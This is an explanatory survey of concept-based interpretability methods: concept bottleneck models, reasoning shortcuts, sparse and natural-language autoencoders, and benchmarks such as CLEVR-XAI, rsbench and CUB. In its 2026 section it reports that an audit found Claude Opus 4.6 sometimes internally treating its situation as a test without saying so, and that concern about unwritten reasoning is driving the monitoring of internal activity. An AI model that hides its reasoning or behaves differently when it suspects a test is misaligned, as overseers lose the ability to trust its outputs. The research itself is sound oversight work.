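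The design assumes that the concepts contain everything in the picture that matters for the answer. If the list is incomplete, the model either becomes less accurate or passes the missing information through in another way, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, it might learn to give "indoor" a strength of 0.81 for kitchens and 0.84 for bathrooms, and the second part could use that difference to tell them apart. According to Knab and colleagues, leakage is more likely when strengths can take any value than when they are yes or no, and when the two parts are trained together. Training them separately reduces leakage but may require concept labels for both parts.

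A bottleneck model may also have a reasoning shortcut, meaning it gives correct final answers using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. Suppose a model has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. If it reports every red object as "blue" and every blue one as "red", all its answers will still be right, and no amount of training on the answers alone will reveal the swap.

A low concept strength can be hard to interpret even when the concept is detected correctly. Knab and colleagues observe that a strength near 0 for "outdoors" could mean that there is little evidence of an outdoor scene, that the scene is definitely not outdoors, or that the model has no information either way.

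Early bottleneck models learned their concepts from labels that people provided. In many recent ones, a language model proposes the list of concepts, and a model such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, sets each concept's strength by measuring how well the picture fits the phrase. This saves a lot of labelling, but a concept such as "cosy" then means whatever CLIP associates with the word, which may not be what people mean by it.

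### Sparse autoencoders and other methods of discovery

The methods described so far can only find concepts that someone has thought of in advance. Unsupervised methods look for patterns in the activity first and name them later. Some group similar activity patterns into clusters. Others, including sparse autoencoders, look for a set of building blocks that can be combined to reconstruct the activity.

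A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. The usual version first encodes the activity z as a list of feature strengths a, and then decodes those strengths to get an approximation ẑ of the original:

a = max(0, W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂a + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants. The "max" sets any negative strength to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction in the model's activity that belongs to one feature. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

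‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ).

The first term is the squared distance between the original activity and the approximation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and a larger λ means that fewer of them will be active. (The columns of W₂ have to keep a fixed length, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the columns.)

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and three features are available, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. It could also use only the third at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the smaller total, so training favours it.

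This example has three features for only two units, and real sparse autoencoders have far more features than the layer has units. They are designed this way because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to separate such mixtures.

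At this stage each feature has only a number. To name it, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which language models write the descriptions, and five ways to score them. A typical check is whether someone who knows only the description can predict which new texts will activate the feature.

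As in a Bongard problem, positive examples alone can fit several concepts. If every example is about a lawsuit over a broken contract, "law", "contracts" and "disputes" fit equally well.

Like a bottleneck model, a set of discovered features can also explain an individual answer. One method that Kůr and colleagues describe, ICE, multiplies the average strength of each feature by its weight for the answer. Strictly speaking, though, this explains a slightly different model, one that uses the approximation ẑ in place of the real activity z. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the difference:

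typical output error ≤ L × typical reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the activity. If L is 5 and the typical reconstruction error is 0.1, the outputs of the two models typically differ by no more than 0.5. This guarantee is about the model only. A set of features can reconstruct the activity perfectly without any of them making sense to a person.

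### Four claims about human concepts

Lee and colleagues write that, for people to understand a model, it must use the same conceptual "alphabet" as they do. When researchers say that a model's concepts match human ones, they may be making any of four claims:

- People can recognise the concept when they see its name or some examples.
- The concept has the same extension as the human one, so it covers the same cases.
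- The concept is organised as human categories are, with similar typical and untypical members, a similar place in a hierarchy and similar ways of combining with other concepts.
- The model really uses the concept to produce its answers.

None of these claims implies the others. For example, suppose researchers are looking for the concept "bird" in a network that classifies photographs.

They might find a feature whose strongest examples are all songbirds on branches. Almost anyone would recognise it as "bird". But it could also respond to bare branches, miss penguins and hens, and respond more strongly to an autumn leaf than to an owl. The network's later layers might also not use it. In that case people can recognise the concept, but the other three claims are false.

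A concept in an explanation can have the same extension as a human concept even when people cannot recognise it. For example, a classifier with a weight for each of several thousand units in a network might separate every photograph of a bird from every other photograph. A person could not tell from the weights what the classifier detects, but it would be obvious from the sorted photographs, so recognition depends partly on how an explanation presents a concept. If the classifier answers only yes or no, it also treats penguins and robins as equally good examples of birds, whereas people consider robins more typical. The classifier may also use information that the network itself never uses.

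For the third claim, suppose a network's activity places robins near the centre of a cluster, hens further out and penguins at the edge, with the whole cluster inside a larger one for animals. This is roughly how people organise birds, but the network's boundary for "bird" might still exclude penguins and include some bats, no single direction in the cluster might mean anything to a person, and the network's answer might depend on something else. Conversely, a network can organise classes with ordinary names in an unfamiliar way. Lee and colleagues show a hierarchy that researchers extracted from an image network, which grouped classes by how similar their typical backgrounds looked rather than by zoology. People also have more than one hierarchy, since dogs and cats belong together as pets as well as mammals.

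Finally, the network might rely on a faint pattern left by one make of camera, because most of the bird photographs in its training data came from that camera. If removing the pattern makes the "bird" score fall sharply, the network uses it. But people would not recognise the pattern, it picks out photographs from one make of camera rather than birds, and it has no place in any human hierarchy of concepts.

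The claim that the model uses a concept is about faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A recognisable concept tends to make an explanation more plausible, but it does not make the explanation more faithful. An explanation in terms of the camera pattern would be faithful, but most people would find it absurd.

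Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a reason to distinguish the two in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues report that several methods of explaining networks, including linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activity still depends on the input, so a classifier may find "stripes" in it. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives, and a random network is an obvious one to include.

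The methods provide evidence for different claims, as the table shows.

| Method | Can people recognise the concept? | Does it cover the same cases? | Does the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The researcher chooses a familiar concept | The classifier's accuracy on new examples is evidence | The TCAV score measures sensitivity to small changes |
| Network Dissection | The name comes from the probe dataset | The overlap is evidence, for the strongest responses only | No evidence |
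| Concept bottleneck model | A person or language model chooses the names | Accuracy on labelled concepts is evidence, if labels exist | The answer depends on the strengths by design, whatever they mean |
| Sparse autoencoder | A person or language model names the feature afterwards | Predicting new activations from the name is evidence | Researchers have to change the feature and observe the output |

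None of the four methods measures how concepts are organised, so the table has no column for it. TCAV and Network Dissection treat each concept separately, and a linear bottleneck model adds the concepts up. Researchers need a further comparison with data from people to find out whether a model ranks robins above penguins as examples of birds, or puts both under "animal".

### Where the methods stand in 2026

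Research on bottleneck models has grown quickly. Knab and colleagues' survey, published in May 2026, includes two papers from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, and most of the models use continuous strengths, which are more prone to leakage. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage and to check whether a strength reflects the concept it is named after. But Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure, so two papers can both report an "interpretable" model without having checked the same thing.

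One of two current challenges to sparse autoencoders is the argument that they may be unnecessary. Cammarata, who once accepted superposition, now thinks that researchers misread the early evidence and that the confusing units in older image networks came mostly from design faults and weak tools. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to such a network's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons are active only sparsely, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study the model's own units, as Network Dissection did, without worrying whether a second network had reconstructed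 them properly.

The other pressure comes from methods that translate internal activity directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that a sparse autoencoder can describe activity only as a sum of features from a fixed list, that the list may have gaps, and that someone still has to interpret each feature. Their method keeps the idea of encoding and decoding but puts ordinary text in the middle. One language model receives the activity and writes a description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity. Training rewards both for making the average squared distance

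‖original activity − reconstructed activity‖²

as small as possible. The trained versions reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse (and the carrots to cheese), turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet in line with the change, most often with "mouse" or "house". This result is evidence that the model uses what the description mentions. A sensible-looking description alone could not provide that evidence.

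The reconstruction goal does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They are readable because both models were first trained on summaries written by another model, and because an additional penalty discourages departures from ordinary language. The descriptions do contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and they trust a statement more if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text.

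Plain-language descriptions are easy to recognise, but they make it harder to check whether a concept covers the same cases as the human one. A sparse autoencoder feature has a strength for every input, so researchers can list the inputs that activate it, whereas a description such as "the user may not be a native English speaker" comes with no such list. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) avoids this problem by training a language model to write example texts instead of descriptions. Given a direction in another model's activity, the language model writes texts that should activate that direction strongly, and researchers can run the other model on them to check whether they do. The texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out of training, though a reader still has to work out what the examples have in common.

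The interpretability teams at two large AI companies have also changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, the kind of work for which sparse autoencoders were designed. It now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output will miss problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos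 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity directly. Another reason is that Anthropic has to investigate unwanted behaviour, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Translating internal activity into text is one way to do this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

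## Do explanations recover the concepts built into synthetic images?

The designers of a computer-drawn scene know exactly what it contains and decide which objects and properties determine the right answer, so they can check whether an explanation identifies them.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, evaluated heatmaps against known correct regions of synthetic images. They used CLEVR's generator to make 10,000 new scenes and drew each one twice. The second version has no lighting and gives every object its own flat colour, so it shows which pixels belong to which object. They used the program behind each CLEVR question to work out which object the question is about. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region, or mask, is that sphere's pixels. The dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions of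 this kind and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several objects.

### Scoring a heatmap

A heatmap gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered. Arras and colleagues compare these numbers with the mask in two ways:

mass accuracy = (total heat inside the mask) ÷ (total heat in the image)

rank accuracy = (how many of the K hottest pixels are inside the mask) ÷ K,

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose the sphere covers 200 pixels and receives 40 of the image's 50 units of heat, and 130 of the 200 hottest pixels are on it. The mass accuracy is 0.8 and the rank accuracy is 0.65. A few extremely hot pixels in the wrong place can ruin the mass accuracy but hardly affect the rank accuracy.

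The researchers applied ten explanation methods to a network that answered 98% of the simple questions correctly. They scored only the heatmaps for correct answers. The table gives average scores for five of the methods.

| Method | How it makes a heatmap | Mass accuracy, right object | Rank accuracy, right object | Mass accuracy, any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the answer's score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
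| Integrated gradients | Adds up each pixel's effect as a blank image gradually turns into the real one | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | Traces the score's sensitivity back to the pixels, keeping only positive signals | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | Measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | Enlarges a coarse map from the last layer that keeps track of position | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

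Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients both put nearly all their heat on objects rather than the bare background, but layer-wise relevance propagation was better at picking the right object. Grad-CAM did worst, partly because its map is coarse. Counting only large objects raised its rank accuracy to 0.55.

These scores are probably higher than an ordinary user would get, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its score on this same benchmark. For integrated gradients, changing the starting image from grey to black lowered mass accuracy from 0.71 to 0.27.

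The researchers could not settle on a single correct mask for the complex questions. For "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?", the narrowest mask covers the sphere and that cube, while a wider one includes everything to the left of the sphere, since the program has to process those objects too. Layer-wise relevance propagation had an average mass accuracy of 0.82 with the narrowest masks and 0.91 with the widest ones that still depended on the question, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

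Even a perfect score would not show which concept the network had used, just as the bright patch over the parrot's head did not. The mask for the tiny cyan sphere is the same whether the question asks for its colour, shape, size or material. A network that answers the material question as intended has to use all four properties, three to find the sphere and one to answer, and all four are in the same place. To tell these properties apart, researchers need explanations that name concepts and a record of which concepts are present.

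### A model that swaps red and blue

The earlier example, in which a model judges whether two shapes have the same colour, can be extended to three colours: red, blue and yellow. The model first labels the colour of each shape. A fixed rule then answers "yes" if the two labels match and "no" if they differ. The model is trained only on whether its final answers are right. It learns to label red shapes "blue" and blue shapes "red", but labels yellow shapes correctly.

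| True colours | Reported colours | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Blue, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Blue, blue | Red, red | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow, yellow | Yellow, yellow | Yes | Yes |
| Red, blue | Blue, red | No | No |
| Red, yellow | Blue, yellow | No | No |
| Blue, yellow | Red, yellow | No | No |

The model answers every question correctly, but if the three colours are equally common, it gives only a third of the shapes the correct colour label. When it classifies two red squares as matching, its explanation is that both are blue. The explanation is faithful, because the model computed its answer from two "blue" labels, but it will mislead anyone who takes "blue" in its ordinary sense.

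More training data would not help, because three names can be assigned to three colours in six ways, and all six lead to the same answer for any given picture. One assignment is correct, three swap a pair of colours, and two get every colour wrong.

This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that the risk of a shortcut depends on the rule, the training examples, the training goal and the kinds of concepts the network can learn. For example, if no training picture pairs a red shape with a yellow one, the model can also call both colours "red" without making a mistake.

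Marconato and colleagues describe a simple test for tasks in which the same network reads each object separately. The test gives all the objects the same value and checks whether the answer reveals that value. The colour task fails because two red shapes and two blue shapes both produce "yes", so a model could answer perfectly and still get every colour wrong. Adding two digits passes because each pair of equal digits, such as 1 + 1 or 2 + 2, has a different sum. If the training examples include every pair of digits, a model whose sums are nearly always right must also read nearly all the digits correctly.

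The consequences can be serious if someone reuses the concepts. Suppose a driving model has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. It can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should. If someone then installs it in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it may not stop for pedestrians.

A model can also satisfy a rule without learning anything about it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a model that never detects a pedestrian can't break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Models are most likely to do this when rules provide most of the training signal and labelled answers are scarce.

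### Measuring concepts with rsbench

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. For each picture, rsbench records the true concepts as well as the correct answer.

| Task | What the model sees | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half and MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two handwritten digits, with only some pairs in the training set | Their sum |
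| MNMath | Several handwritten digits | The results of a set of equations |
| MNLogic | A row of handwritten zeros and ones | Whether they satisfy a logical formula |
| Kand-Logic | Several Kandinsky figures with three shapes each | Whether the figures fit a common pattern |
| CLE4EVR | A scene like those in CLEVR | Whether two objects share both colour and shape |
| BDD-OIA | A photograph from a car's dashboard | Which driving actions are safe |
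| SDD-OIA | A computer-drawn traffic scene | Which driving actions are safe |

In Kand-Logic, the figures fit the pattern if they all have the same number of shapes in the same colour, or the same number of the same kind of shape. For instance, each figure might have exactly two shapes that share a colour. The rule treats red, blue and yellow alike, so a model can swap them and still classify the figures correctly. A model can also label shapes as colours, because the rule treats colour and shape alike.

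Bortolotti and colleagues tested five kinds of model. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, are neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network predicts the concepts and the researchers' rules then determine the answer. The third, a concept bottleneck model, learned the step from concepts to answer and was given a small number of concept labels. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a small network that used CLIP's representation of the picture.

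The last two models do not output concepts, so the researchers used TCAV to read them from the models' internal activity. They counted a concept as present if moving the activity in the concept's direction would raise the score of the model's answer. This measure is indirect, because a green light may be clearly visible but count against the answer "stop", and the method would then mark it as absent. Bortolotti and colleagues also warn that a concept may not correspond to a single straight direction, even when TCAV's classifier does well on new examples.

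To score the concepts, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "red" reports that are right) with recall (the share of red shapes it reports as red):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For tasks such as Kand-Logic, they averaged this over the possible values. The model that swaps red and blue gets 0 for each of those colours and 1 for yellow, for an average of 0.33. A second measure, concept collapse, detects models that merge several concepts into one:

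collapse = 1 − (number of values the model reports) ÷ (number of values that occur in the data or the reports).

A model that uses only four of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.6. The colour-swapping model uses all three names, so its collapse is 0 and this measure does not detect the swap.

The table gives average F1 scores for the final answers and for the concepts on three of the tasks.

| Model | MNAdd-EvenOdd, answers | MNAdd-EvenOdd, concepts | Kand-Logic, answers | Kand-Logic, concepts | SDD-OIA, answers | SDD-OIA, concepts |
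|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepProbLog added digits well but misidentified almost all of them. Its collapse was 0.61, so it treated many different digits as the same. Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse on Kand-Logic, so it used all the labels, but it mostly applied them to the wrong things. Its concept score was only 0.35, about what random guessing would give with three equally common values. The bottleneck model identified the concepts best on Kand-Logic but gave the worst answers. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the poor answers to its final step, which only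 adds up weighted concepts and is too simple for the rule.

In another experiment, the models had to say whether an odd number of four handwritten bits were ones. DeepProbLog got 99% of the answers right but read only 51% of the bits correctly. A separate part of the model read each bit, and the answer stays the same if an even number of these parts swap zero and one. If each part was as likely to swap them as not, the model would be expected to read about half the bits correctly.

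The researchers also tried the ambulance rule on the computer-drawn traffic scenes. All five models did worse, with DeepProbLog's F1 score for answers falling from 0.80 to 0.62 and the ordinary network's from 0.93 to 0.47. The network using CLIP fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, although it had the lowest concept score of the five. Its concepts may have been better than TCAV indicated. The captions CLIP learned from must often have mentioned colours, so it would be surprising if its representation could not tell red from blue. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV adds errors, but are inconsistent about their direction. They write in one place that TCAV contributes to the low collapse of the ordinary network and the one using CLIP, and in another that it can make collapse look too high.

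### How to find a shortcut

The most direct way to find a shortcut is to label some concepts. A single labelled red shape would expose the model that swaps red and blue. To correct it, the researchers could label examples of red and blue. The model would then get yellow right too, because it must give each colour a different name. But labels are expensive, and a network that processes the whole picture at once might learn the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Marconato and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, someone would have to label every possible combination of concepts.

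Adding a second task that uses the same concepts can also help. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model could read these as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4 and get both right. If the model also has to predict whether the first digit is larger, it can no longer read 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, but it can read them as 4 and 1. Marconato and colleagues write that requiring the product as well as the sum leaves only the intended reading. This isn't quite right for these two examples, because a model that swaps 4 and 5 gets the same sum and product. Requiring the sum, the product and the comparison does leave only the intended reading.

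Researchers can also count the shortcuts before training a model. The rsbench program countrss turns the task into a logical formula and counts the ways of reading the concepts that give the right answer for every training example. A count above one means shortcuts exist. For three bits and a training set with every combination, Bortolotti and colleagues report 6 readings for the rule "all three are ones" and 24 for "an odd number are ones", which has the odd-or-even structure of Type VI.

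Both numbers are easy to reproduce. The model can match its three bits to the true ones in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, one of which is correct. Under the odd-number rule, it can also swap zero and one for any two of the three bits, or for none. That gives four options for each of the six matchings, or 24 readings in total. With only one training example, the total rises to 192.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the equal treatment of red and blue. One of its methods searches for every shortcut, and another adds constraints until none are left. These methods show which shortcuts a model could learn, but they don't test whether a particular model has learned them.

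One option for an existing model without concept labels is to train several versions and compare their concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* does this by training a group of networks to answer correctly while encouraging them to disagree about concepts. In the colour task, different networks would give the same shape different names, so their average would show low confidence in all three colours. A single neurosymbolic model, by contrast, tends to be very confident about wrong concepts. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

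Some remedies work only for merged concepts. Training a model to redraw the picture from its concepts discourages it from calling both red and yellow "red", because that label would not determine which colour to paint. This does not prevent a swap, because the model can learn to paint "blue" shapes red. A swap is easy to repair afterwards by renaming the concepts, but renaming cannot separate merged colours.

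Bottleneck models that learn their final step can reach right answers from wrong concepts in even more ways, because a wrong rule can make up for the wrong concepts. Suppose the only colours are red and blue, and the model swaps them for the left-hand shape only. The reported colours then differ exactly when the true colours match, so if the model also learns to answer "yes" when the reported colours differ, all its answers are right. Marconato and colleagues note that concept labels can correct the concepts in such a model without necessarily correcting the rule.

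### When the model takes another route

CLEVR-XAI and rsbench both compare an explanation with what the designers put into the picture. If a model solves the task in a way the designers did not intend, a faithful explanation will disagree with the benchmark. For instance, Arras and colleagues point out that their CLEVR-XAI masks leave out shadows, although a network could use an object's shadow to recognise its shape. A faithful heatmap of such a network would mark the shadow and lose points. A program that ignored the network and coloured in the object named in the question would get a perfect score.

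Arras and colleagues tried to make it unlikely that the network could answer without using the right object. The background is plain and objects often overlap, so a network can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it. They also analysed colour questions separately, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The best methods' scores changed little, and they concluded that the network mainly relies on the right object whatever the question. This conclusion is reasonable but partly circular, because their evidence for it comes from the heatmaps they are testing.

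The CLEVR-XAI results also conflict with those of an earlier kind of test, in which researchers scramble a network's weights and check whether its heatmaps change. A heatmap that stays the same can't reveal much about what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed this test and guided backpropagation failed it, but guided backpropagation ranked higher on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that scrambling takes the network too far from its normal operation to be a precise test. However, the two tests also measure different things. The scrambling test checks whether a heatmap depends on the network at all, while CLEVR-XAI checks whether it matches the designers' mask, which tests faithfulness only if the network uses the intended object.

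The meaning of a low concept score in rsbench depends on the model. DeepProbLog's rules work directly on the concepts it outputs, so if it outputs "blue" for a red square, the model has the wrong concept and the explanation is faithful. An ordinary network's score also depends on TCAV, so a low score may mean that the network has the wrong concept or that TCAV misidentified the right one.

The network might also compare the colours of the two shapes directly, without classifying either one, and answer "yes" if the difference is small enough. A faithful explanation would then mention this difference, which is not on the benchmark's list of concepts. To test for this, researchers could repaint one of two matching red squares a slightly different red. A network that classifies both as red should still answer "yes", while one that measures the difference may change its answer.

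## Do explanations agree with concepts people have labelled in photographs and texts?

Photographs, unlike computer-drawn scenes, come with no record of what they contain, so people must label them before researchers can check whether an explanation names the right concepts. Many researchers use Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. People labelled the photographs with 312 attributes, such as "black throat" and "striped wing", and researchers often keep only the 112 that apply to at least ten species. CUB also marks the centre of body parts such as the beak and the throat.

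These labels stand in for human concepts. The photographs that people labelled "black throat" are a sample of the cases that concept covers. If an explanation mentions a black throat for the same photographs, its concept probably covers roughly the same cases. The labels don't show whether a model uses the concept or how typical each bird is as an example of it, and they leave out any concept that was not on the list.

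### Are the named attributes in the photograph?

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model needs far fewer concept labels than an ordinary one. It starts from a network that can already classify pictures. For each concept, it uses about 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it to find a concept activation vector. A picture's score for the concept is how far the network's activity for that picture extends in the vector's direction, and a final linear layer computes the answer from these scores.

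Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, built such a model for CUB and compared it with the labels. The model identified 59% of the birds correctly, while the original network managed 75%.

Their importance metric takes one concept at a time. It compares the concept's weights for the 200 species, w, with the labels for those species, v:

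similarity = (w · v) ÷ (length of w × length of v).

A score of 1 means the two lists have the same pattern, and −1 means they have opposite patterns. The scores ranged from 0.64 for a solid tail pattern to −0.63 for black eyes. Aysel and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. However, a weight reflects how useful a concept is for telling species apart, while a label records whether the species has it. Most of the birds presumably have black eyes, so large positive weights on that concept would do little to help a classifier tell species apart. The score for black eyes was 0.82 when the researchers used the concept's average strength for each species instead of its weights.

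The existence metric is easier to interpret. For each photograph, the researchers ranked the concepts by their contribution to the answer (weight times strength) and checked whether the labels included the top ones. Even when the model identified the bird correctly, the labels included the top concept only 55% of the time and, on average, 46% of the top five. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", and "black throat" came fourth.

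When the researchers ranked concepts by strength alone, the top one was present 84% of the time, so much of the disagreement arises in the final step. Some may also come from how the explanation presents a contribution. Strengths in a post-hoc model can be negative, and a negative strength times a negative weight counts in favour of an answer. "White throat" could therefore rank first because the throat is not white, in which case the reasoning would be sensible but the label misleading.

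For the location metric, Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept and checked whether the centre of the relevant body part fell in the hottest region. The table gives the results for the top concept. The middle column shows how often a randomly placed region of the same size would contain that centre.

| Size of the hottest region | Expected by chance (%) | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the image | 8 | 13 |
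| One quarter | 25 | 33 |
| One half | 50 | 59 |

The heatmaps were only slightly better than chance, and birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, which helps any map that favours the middle. In one picture of a nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole body. The test is rough, because the researchers had to guess which body part each of 89 concepts belonged to, and post-hoc models are not designed to produce heatmaps.

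These explanations can be faithful even when a concept's name does not match what its strength measures, as with the model that swaps red and blue. Aysel and colleagues expect a bottleneck model trained on labels for every picture to do better.

### Matching sparse autoencoder features to labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, look for the labelled attribute that each sparse autoencoder feature, or small group of features, fits. They count a feature as active in a photograph if its strength is above zero, and they measure the fit with the F1 score, which can also be written as

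F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A hit is a photograph that has the label and in which the feature is active. A false alarm is a photograph in which the feature is active but the label is absent, and a miss is a photograph that has the label but in which the feature is inactive.

Suppose 20 out of 100 photographs have the label "striped belly". Feature A is active in 12 photographs, and 10 of these have the label. It has 10 hits, 2 false alarms and 10 misses, so its score is 20 ÷ 32, or about 0.63. Feature B is active in 9 other photographs, 8 of them labelled, and scores 16 ÷ 29, or 0.55. If activity in either feature counts as a detection, there are 18 hits, 3 false alarms and 2 misses, and the score rises to 36 ÷ 41, or 0.88.

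Autoencoders often split a concept among several features in this way. Klotz and colleagues therefore choose the best feature, set aside the labelled photographs it accounts for, and look for another feature that fits the rest. They stop at three features, or earlier if the score stops improving. The resulting groups of features consistently fitted the attributes better than single features did.

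An autoencoder with thousands of features will match some attributes by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They tested four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the activity of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Besides CUB, they used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

Even a good match may arise only because certain things often appear together in photographs. One feature matched "sports ball", but the four photographs that activated it most were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test whether a feature responds to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues had an image-editing model change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and keep everything else the same. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures. They also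 made 2,534 pairs from COCO by removing one kind of object from each scene.

The features matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the "spotted" features switch on in 40 and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The "solid" features switch off in 30 and on in 10, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first change minus the second:

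0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55.

Untrained autoencoders and random activity scored close to zero, as they should. Three older interpretability measures did not reliably pass this kind of check, and one of them scored an untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones.

The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For one common type of autoencoder, trained on CLIP's activity for the bird photographs, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features. The response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller number of features and then fell sharply. The additional features correlated with the labelled attributes but did not respond properly when the attributes changed. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

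They also checked attributes that the editing was supposed to leave alone. The features matched to these attributes switched on or off about 21% of the time for birds and 12% for COCO. The bird rate is high if the aim is to show that a feature responds to a single attribute, though the researchers call these rates low. Some of the changes may come from the pictures themselves, because the researchers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs when they rechecked a sample that had passed their automatic filter.

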